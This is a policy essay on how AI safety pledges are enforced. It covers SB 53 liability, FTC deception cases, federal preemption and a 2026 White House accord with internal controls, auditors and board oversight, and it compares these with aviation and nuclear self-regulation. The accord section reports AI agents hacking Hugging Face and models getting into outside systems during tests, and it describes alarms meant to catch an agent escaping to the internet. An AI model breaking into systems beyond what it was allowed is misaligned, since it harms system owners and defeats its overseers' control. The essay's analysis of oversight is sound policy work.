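One company's example can't show whether liability leads companies to weaken their frameworks, and nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of frameworks from before and after January 2026. Companies also weakened their promises when they faced no penalty. xAI, for example, dropped its thresholds before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. So far, competition seems to explain the retreats at least as well as liability does. Liability could matter more if California ever wins a large penalty for a broken framework, because companies' lawyers would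 then read every sentence of the next version.

### Broken promises as deception

The United States had a way to punish companies for breaking their promises long before SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and has often treated a company's failure to follow its own privacy policy as deception.

Facebook is the best-known example. In 2011, the FTC charged that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly shared it or made it public. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order, final in 2012, that banned further privacy misrepresentations and required independent privacy assessments for 20 years. In 2019, the FTC accused Facebook of violating that order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue in the previous year.

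The case shows that this approach can be powerful but slow. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so a broken promise leads to an order, and large fines follow only if the company breaks that order too. In Facebook's case this took almost eight years, during which a frontier developer would have replaced its models many times.

To win a similar case about an AI safety promise, the FTC would have to show that the company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It would not have to prove intent to deceive. A statement such as "we test every model for help with biological weapons before release" would be a good basis for a case if the company had skipped the test, but a promise to take "appropriate" precautions would be hard to challenge.

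Materiality might be harder to prove for safety commitments than for privacy promises. People who use a photo-sharing service care who sees their photos, but few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's threshold for biological weapons. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may not be its customers. A bank or hospital that bought an AI system after reading the developer's safety framework would be a more convincing victim.

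The FTC does not appear to have brought such a case against a frontier developer, but states have begun to bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and four of its ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. That case is mainly about whether ChatGPT is safe for its users. California's suit comes closer to testing whether a broken safety promise counts as deception, because it accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how it contains and monitors experimental models. Neither case has yet produced a ruling on that question.

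### The federal attempt to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarizes the order, which describes 50 discordant state standards as a problem. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one, as can an agency using authority granted by Congress, and a court can strike one down. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

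In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal AI framework that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

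Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the November midterm results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard.

SB 53 already defers to the federal government in some cases. California's emergency office can let companies meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, which would spare them from reporting twice. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A federal department that buys AI models could therefore weaken some of the Act's duties for a particular company through its contracts, without any new law.

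If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a similar duty, companies could again break their frameworks without penalty. States might still be able to sue under general consumer law, as California has done, depending on how Congress worded the override.

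## The White House accord of 2026 and how governments present AI pledges

While Congress argued over a federal AI law, the White House went back to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on how the companies would check their own safety work. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

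Over the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems during tests, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that Google had made a similar admission. All four companies signed the accord.

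The White House also had electoral reasons to reassure people about AI, and these had little to do with escaped agents. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report, describes local opposition to data centres as a political problem for Republicans before the November midterms.

### What the companies signed

The accord seems to have begun with one of its signatories, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner a week earlier. He was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg then sent round a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support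 for it. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of control. The last column of the table gives the dates that they accepted in December.

| Layer | What it is supposed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
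| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

If an AI agent in a hacking test finds a way onto the open internet, the internal controls should block it or raise an alarm. The internal team should already have checked that the alarm works, perhaps by staging an escape, and the external auditor should have looked at how the team ran that check. If the auditor found that the alarm had been off for a month, the board committee should hear about it and make somebody turn the alarm back on.

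This is a sensible design, and the summer's incidents suggest that companies needed something like it. It also calls for an outside audit, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires. But the company pays for every layer, the findings go to its own board, and nobody in the process has a duty to report them to the public or the government.

Under the accord, the controls should cover areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies also have to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is plainly a response to the summer's events. The word "unintended" is probably there because companies sell models for legitimate security work, where the goal is to break into a system. It could also let a company argue about what it had intended.

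Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had previously promised to. The clearest additions are the independent board committee and the external auditor, since earlier pledges were mostly for outside testing. A tester attacks a model to see what it can do, while an auditor checks whether the company's procedures work, including between tests.

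### Who stayed out

More than 30 people attended the White House lunch, but the leaders of only six companies signed the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but neither company signed, for reasons that are unclear. Both companies signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so they are unlikely to object to pledges in general.

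Microsoft develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has an interest in the accord's success without having promised anything. Amazon, which also trains models, did not sign either, and it was among the companies that had failed to file a second report with the OECD. Nvidia did sign, although it is mainly a chipmaker and the duties will be less of a burden to it than to a company like OpenAI. The signatories look more like the people Zuckerberg and Huang could recruit in a week than a carefully chosen list of frontier developers.

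### From words to dates

The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". By December, a task force of officials called the Super Intelligence Force had the job. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies.

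The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published the dates that evening in a statement on X. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, another Reuters report, quotes much of the statement. Dates make a promise far easier to check. On 1 January, anyone can ask OpenAI or Meta whether it has hired an auditor, which is a simpler question than any of the 2023 commitments allowed, and a company that declines to answer will appear not to have hired one.

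The order of the dates is odd, however. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December but do not need minimum standards for their controls until 31 January, so an auditor hired on time will start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. The board committees should meet to review compliance by the same day the standards are due. A committee that meets on schedule could confirm that the documents exist, but it could not learn much about whether the controls work.

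Several other points remain undefined, including the scope of the controls. The December statement refers to monitoring models "around critical areas", but it is unclear how far these areas extend beyond the three kinds of threat named in the accord. For example, they may or may not include manipulation of users, or a model that helps to train its successor.

The accord also leaves unclear who counts as independent. American law bars a company's financial auditor from selling it many kinds of consulting, because an auditor with a large consulting contract has a reason to be lenient. The accord has no such rule, so a firm that designs a developer's safety controls could apparently also audit them. A board committee may not be independent either. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and a director who depends on them may hesitate to tell him to halt a training run.

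The accord also sets no deadline for auditors to finish. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the December dates cover only hiring. As far as published accounts show, the companies have not agreed to give the audit reports to the task force or to publish them. Because an intelligence chief leads the task force, it is well placed to handle secret findings but may be less inclined to share them.

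The last gap is that the accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks its word. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed deadline. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He also noted that an audit, the accord's strongest tool, does not itself stop an incident.

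Older laws may be part of the answer. If a large developer announced an audit that never took place, it might breach SB 53's ban on false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Google, Meta and Nvidia also have public shareholders, and misleading them is illegal. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoing involving AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive promises. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made the commission's chairman in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force and should know how such cases work. But these laws punish lying about an audit, so they would do little about a superficial audit that a developer reported honestly.

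### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding". This is true in a narrow sense, because anyone who makes a promise has a moral reason to keep it, but inattentive listeners are likely to remember mainly the word "binding". A moral obligation has force only if other people can see when it is breached and care about it, and the accord does little to help them see a breach.

Specialist reporters differ on whether the pledges are binding. LaCasse, writing for an association of privacy professionals, describes the December deadlines as "binding" a few lines before reporting that the consequences of missing them are unknown. Stan describes the same pledges as voluntary. Other readers could understandably be unsure which description is right.

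Trump went further with reporters on the White House driveway. "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," he said, and "it really is a form of protection". A constitution divides power between institutions and lets one overrule another, but the accord doesn't change who holds power. The comparison would be closer if the task force could order a company to act on an audit, which nobody has proposed.

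Trump also praised the companies' past conduct as "tremendous self-policing". He offered no evidence, and several of the executives standing behind him had spent the previous weeks explaining how their models had broken into other people's computers. His praise was as uninformative as coverage from the careless outlet in the media model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, because he gave it to all six companies at once, before any of them had done anything under the accord.

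Earlier that day, the president had told a different audience that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and would not support guardrails. The accord is more open to rules, and its final paragraph states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The 2023 commitments were less vague. According to the text the White House published, the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. A company that listened to Trump on 29 September would conclude that no federal law was coming from him, whether or not it kept its promise.

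The executives were more restrained than the president. Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called the accord "a start". Zuckerberg told reporters it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Huang was warmer, saying there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". AFP took this as faint praise, but he may have meant it kindly, since two weeks earlier he had publicly urged AI companies to test each other's models before release. The description was inaccurate because the accord has the companies hire outsiders to do the grading, though they also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

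Most of the enthusiasm came from people who had not signed the accord. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference at which 44 countries redesigned the world's monetary system. The accord has so far produced a task force and five dates, whereas Bretton Woods produced the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which had staff, money and rules for members.

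Londono (2026) is more measured in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation. Londono calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, and thought that innovation could include better safety methods.

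Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" just after the hacking incidents, because he expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, rejected the approach altogether, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, since the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Londono and Pascal disagree more about whether a promise of this kind can be enough than about what the accord contains, and the accord is still too new to provide evidence for either view.

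### A new name for AI

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal effect is small. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order applies to new official communications and does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. For now, the new term covers everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, including simple software that makes predictions or recommendations. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition.

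Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. Trump explained on 4 December that the technology is "not artificial, it's super" and that the new term is more accurate. He added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that some care was needed.

The name's effect on what people want from government is hard to predict. "Super" is a word from advertising, and may make AI sound like a better version of something familiar. But AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and many of the gravest warnings about AI concern such a system. A citizen who hears that the government already runs on super intelligence, and that nothing terrible has happened, might discount those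 warnings, while another might be alarmed to hear that it has arrived.

The confusion is more certain than either effect. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still saying "AI" more than two months later. Wiley's lawyers warn that federal language may drift away from the terms in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes. This works slightly against harmonisation. A company that reports to California on "artificial intelligence" and to Washington on "super intelligence" would have to explain that both terms refer to the same models.

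### A regulator run by the industry

Before the accord, some of the same companies were discussing a more ambitious arrangement. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the securities industry's self-regulator. By mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

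FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. An AI equivalent could apply one test to every company and publish comparable results. The accord cannot do this because each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own internal standards, so six audits may measure six different things. A single body would also depend less on any one client than an auditor that wants its contract renewed, though it would still depend on the industry as a whole.

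One weakness of the analogy is that FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An expelled broker therefore loses its livelihood, while a developer expelled from a purely voluntary AI body would lose only the right to display the body's logo. Industries have built inspection bodies without such a law, as American nuclear operators did, but those operators already answered to a government regulator that could shut their plants.

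A law could add the compulsion that voluntary pledges lack. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to build outside evaluators into their development process. Amodei has also proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" so that they can verify whether a company keeps its commitments. Evaluators with this access could find out whether a promised safeguard was running, which is hard to do with only a copy of the model or published reports.

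Even then, companies may not fix the problems that testers find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants common ways of measuring risk, channels for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to repair what the testers find. Bogen warns that without a clear division of responsibility, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise", and adds that outside assessments have repeatedly shown their limits in other industries, from finance to aviation. The accord includes something like a duty to repair, since the board committee must see that problems get fixed, but only the company knows whether the committee has done so.

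### Does a pledge weaken demand for a law?

People who hear that AI companies have agreed to act safely may feel less need for a law that requires it. If so, a government that announces a voluntary accord could weaken the demand for regulation even if the accord achieves nothing.

The best evidence comes from outside AI. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran survey experiments on US voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often press for environmental rules. Participants read about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then answered questions about government regulation. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on stricter rules, most of all when every company in the industry had joined.

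The result for officials and activists is more surprising than the one for voters, because people who work on a subject might be expected to see through a modest gesture. They apparently didn't, at least not entirely. Their judgement may also have been reasonable, since passing a law takes effort and there is less to gain from one if companies are already doing part of the job.

Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) studied a similar question in Switzerland, where voters were debating whether to hold companies legally responsible for harm they do abroad. They found that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate how firms behave abroad. Even so, a narrow majority of Swiss voters backed binding rules in a 2020 referendum, and the proposal failed only because most cantons rejected it.

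A loss of public pressure can undermine the voluntary promise as well as the law. In the toy inequality, a company keeps its word partly because a breach might bring on regulation. Suppose keeping a promise costs 10, customers' trust and the fear of getting caught are together worth 7, and the feared law would cost 40. If a breach raises the chance of that law by 10 percentage points, the threat adds 4, for a total of 11, and the company keeps its promise. If the signing ceremony has calmed the public so much that the same breach raises the chance by only 5 points, the threat adds 2, for a total of 9, and the company breaks its promise.

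It is uncertain how far these experiments apply to the accord. Survey respondents read a short description and answer at once, while the public may miss the news, distrust the president who delivers it, or hear a month later that another model has escaped. AFP found the reaction to the accord muted, with much of the online discussion about a misprint under Trump's signature that read "Unites States". A pledge that few people noticed is unlikely to have changed many minds. The missing signatures should also have weakened the effect, if Malhotra and colleagues' finding about whole industries applies to AI.

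The debate about legislation also continued. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published new statements on how AI should be regulated, and Bill Gates had written an open letter asking Congress for a dedicated AI regulator. LaCasse expected new arguments over AI safety in the incoming Congress, which Democrats will lead. This suggests that the accord has not settled the debate in Washington, though we can't tell what would have happened without the accord. Legislators and billionaires also follow the subject far more closely than most voters do.

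Researchers could run a cheap experiment on the accord itself. They could tell one group about the summer's hacking incidents, a second about the incidents and the accord, and a third about both and the accord's lack of penalties, then ask all three how much they want a federal law. If the second group wanted a law less than the first did, but the third wanted one as much as the first, the problem would lie mainly in how officials describe the pledge, and they could fix it by being more candid.

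### Two other pledges

Two European pledges followed within ten weeks. French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). In early December, companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten principles for developing AI. The principles began with a meeting King Charles III held at a house in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that organises conferences, wrote the text.

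| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convened by | Donald Trump | Emmanuel Macron | King Charles III |
| Companies include | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Outside checks | An auditor hired by each company | Testing "where appropriate" | None known |
| Deadlines | Yes, since December | No | None known |

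The Paris Call also commits its signatories to share alerts about serious incidents, which the American accord does not appear to do. That could be useful after the summer's incidents. But the signatories did not agree on common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China took part. In September, France had declined to join more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, in calling for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models.

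The Dumfries House Principles are the hardest of the three to check. Developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control, which almost any company could claim to do. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anybody. A constitutional monarch can encourage companies by bringing their executives together, but the king has no agency that could follow up. The principles may be more useful as a statement of what companies think the public wants to hear. Hassabis, for example, used the occasion to say that AI should be a tool for people and that they should never risk "ceding control" to it.

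OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three documents within about ten weeks. If the promises overlap, the later signatures added few new duties, and a reader who counted announcements would overestimate how quickly AI safety was improving that autumn.

### Vouching for companies and publishing evidence

Governments can vouch for AI companies to the public, as Trump did, or they can publish evidence that lets people judge the companies for themselves.

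The December statement contains an example of vouching. Besides the deadlines, the White House announced that the task force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" of AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. According to the statement, these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be true, but members of the public have no way to test it, and the assurance came from a government that wants AI to grow quickly and from companies whose models made the discoveries.

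The International AI Safety Report is an example of the other approach. Governments commissioned it after the first AI summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, who later helped to write the EU code, chairs it. About a hundred researchers contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers decided what the report would contain. They review published research on what AI models can do, what harm these models might cause and how well safeguards work. They cite the studies behind their claims, so readers can check them, and record where experts disagree.

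The report is a limited check on companies. It covers the whole field, so it gives little information about whether a particular company kept a particular promise, and it relies on what developers and outside researchers have published. An annual review can also fall behind a technology that changes every few months. Still, governments that pay for such a report accept that it may embarrass them, whereas officials who appear with executives at a signing have usually decided the message beforehand.

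Vouching is sometimes justified. A government sometimes knows things it can't publish, and a minister who has seen a secret test result may be right to tell people not to panic. But a government's assurances are more credible if the government sometimes criticises companies too.

The accord's first deadline will soon give the White House a choice about how to report on the companies' pledges. On 1 January it could announce that all six companies have honoured their commitments. Or it could name each company's auditor, say what the auditor may examine and when it will finish, and list any other work the auditor does for the company. It could publish these details without revealing trade secrets or helping hackers.

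## Joint safety programmes in aviation and nuclear power

In the American airline and nuclear power industries, companies joined voluntary programmes, told each other about their failures and became safer. Each industry also had a regulator that could shut a company down, and the programmes depended on that regulator more than their admirers sometimes admit. People who think AI companies can largely police themselves often cite these two industries. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines both and concludes that similar programmes could have an important function in AI.

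### How airlines chose what to fix

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997, a White House commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. That year, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses airlines, formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). An FAA analyst described CAST's methods in AeroSafety World (2007).

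CAST had one chair from government and one from industry, and each member organisation sent someone senior enough to make commitments on its behalf. Joining was voluntary, but once members had agreed on a safety measure, they expected each other to carry it out.

The first team studied crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. For each of ten well-documented accidents, it wrote out the chain of events and listed anything that might have broken it. The team then scored the resulting 106 possible measures for effectiveness. A second team asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable and achievable without a long regulatory process, among other tests. Those 106 measures, and 192 more from a study of landing accidents, eventually became 13 projects, each with a plan specifying who would do what, by when and at what cost.

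A permanent data team decided which projects mattered most. It weighted past accidents by severity, estimated how much each project would reduce the risk of each accident, and tracked members' progress on the projects. In simplified terms, if a warning device would prevent a certain crash 80 per cent of the time and half the fleet had it, the team would count 40 per cent of that risk as removed. By October 2007, members had completed 40 of 65 projects.

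The tracking was weaker at first. *Safer Skies Initiative Has Taken Initial Steps to Reduce Accident Rates* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the tracking system did not record deadlines for the main commitments under each measure. Of the five teams that had begun to carry out measures (two in commercial aviation and three in cabin safety), only one had a way to tell whether its measures worked.

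The auditors also pointed out that fatal airline accidents are too rare to judge a single measure by. There were about six a year in the mid-1990s. If accidents occur at random at that rate, detecting a 10 per cent improvement with the usual statistical confidence would take about 120 years of data from before the measure and another 120 from after it. CAST therefore had to rely on more common events, such as engine faults and near misses.

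### How much credit CAST deserves

The FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) reports that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credits the whole fall to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in one paragraph, but in another it credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", which is surely more accurate.

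The AeroSafety World article gives a lower figure of 73 per cent for 2007, just short of the goal. But this figure comes from the data team's model, which estimates how much of the risk in past accidents the completed projects would have removed, and depends on experts' judgements of how well each project works. The original goal concerned the rate of fatal accidents, but the 83 per cent figure measures fatality risk, which also depends on how many people die in each accident.

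That difference could make the result look better than it was. GAO's figures imply that 1994 to 1996 had fewer fatal accidents a year than the average for 1988 to 1997, but the crashes of the mid-1990s killed an unusually large number of people. A measure based on deaths would probably have improved after those years even if nobody had done anything.

CAST's effect is also hard to separate from that of the rules. Airlines began installing better equipment to warn pilots of approaching ground before the FAA made it compulsory in March 2000, and before CAST's team published its final report that June. The airlines, the FAA and CAST could all reasonably claim credit for it. In 1997, the FAA had also moved commuter aircraft with ten or more seats to the stricter rules for large airlines.

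The best evidence for CAST is that the fatal accident rate for large airlines had stayed fairly steady for three decades before it began, according to GAO, despite more than a thousand safety recommendations in the 1990s alone. CAST gave the industry a way to choose between recommendations and get members to act on them. It probably deserves a substantial part of the credit for the later decline, but nobody can say how much because the whole industry took part, leaving no comparison group.

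CAST also seems to have been cheap. It estimated the cost of its plan at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from avoided accidents at more than $670 million a year. Even a tenth of those savings would have covered the cost.

### What the aviation regulator contributed

The FAA helped make it safe to admit mistakes. In 1975, it offered limited immunity to pilots and controllers who promptly reported unsafe conditions. Few did, because the reports went to the agency that could punish them. The next year, the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which had no power over pilots and kept their identities confidential. Audenaerd, Massimini and Orrell (2017), in *Trust, Public-Private Partnerships, and Transportation Safety*, argue that aviation's later success in sharing data depended on this kind of trust. By 2016, airlines accounting for 99 per cent of American commercial operations were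 sharing safety data.

CAST's measures are voluntary, but the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) explains that inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified. If an airline hasn't, the inspector can arrange closer surveillance. The FAA can revoke an airline's right to fly if the airline refuses to obey the law.

Shared data can also reveal a safety measure's side effects. Airlines' reports showed that the ground-warning equipment sometimes sounded when aircraft were in no danger, so pilots were learning to ignore it. Analysts found what caused the false alarms, CAST agreed on two changes, and reports of false alarms fell.

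But voluntary reports don't help if the regulator doesn't act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people in the deadliest American air disaster in more than two decades, according to Malay Mail (2026). Investigators found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport in just over three years. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the "FAA could have used any time", the chief investigator told reporters, according to FlightGlobal. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA failed to act on recommendations from local air traffic controllers.

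### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that nuclear plants needed to do more than meet the regulator's requirements, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Its planners wanted it to set benchmarks for the whole industry, evaluate plants independently and help operators learn from each other's experience, according to the *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*.

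INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit every plant. Around 1990 they visited each one about every 17 months. They compare the plant's work with INPO's objectives, which are more demanding than the legal minimum, and tell the chief executive what they found. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO does not publish the ratings, but its president presents them at a closed meeting of the utilities' chief executives. The head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know that another accident could ruin the whole industry. Utilities also have a financial incentive, because the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

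INPO cannot fine or close a plant; only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can. The two coordinate under non-binding agreements. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), after the NRC revised its procedures in 1990, its inspectors stationed at each plant had to read INPO's reports and check that the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety problem in them. But the inspectors could not keep the reports or use them as grounds for regulatory action.

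This arrangement protects candour, since a plant manager may tell a visiting colleague things they would hide from a regulator, but the public loses some information. GAO found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one case, NRC staff were drafting a notice about faulty settings on a type of pressure-relief valve, but people living near the plants never got it because INPO had already told utilities about the problem. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless of what INPO had done.

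GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. A government that relies on an industry's inspectors may find it hard to rebuild its own inspection teams if the industry's standards slip.

The NRC also publishes its own ratings. For 2025, it put five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which meant extra inspections (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). INPO's confidential ratings supplement these public ones, so they are a poor model for an industry that has no public ratings.

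### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO could achieve by itself. In January 1988, the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, sent the NRC a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's board (Austin, 1988). Pate's letter contains most of the history in this table.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
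|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO | Found declining performance and told the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO | Inspected early and gave the plant a 5, the worst rating |
| June 1986 | NRC | Criticised management and imposed a $200,000 penalty |
| October 1986 | INPO | Inspected again and raised the rating to 4 |
| November 1986 | NRC | Its chairman privately warned the chief executive |
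| 31 March 1987 | NRC | Ordered the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO | Lowered the rating to 5 again |
| January 1988 | INPO | Wrote to the company's board about failures at headquarters |
| April 1989 | NRC | Voted to let the plant restart |

INPO noticed the problems more than two years before the shutdown. It repeatedly warned the right people in writing, and Pate also met the chief executive. But managers became defensive, and the plant kept running.

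INPO also missed the worst problems at the plant. The NRC closed it after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's own investigation then found allegations that nearly every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. At least one witness said that everyone in the control room had been asleep at the same time, and others described video games and rubber-band fights. INPO had raised the plant's rating only five months before the shutdown. Its inspectors presumably missed the sleeping because operators stayed awake when they knew inspectors were in the building.

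The NRC's milder measures did no better than INPO's. In 1986 the NRC complained of a "generally complacent attitude" among the operations staff and imposed a penalty, but this did not fix the problem. The shutdown was different because it was so expensive. It cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. In terms of the toy inequality, INPO had already made it very likely that somebody would notice a failure, but before the shutdown the company lost little when somebody did.

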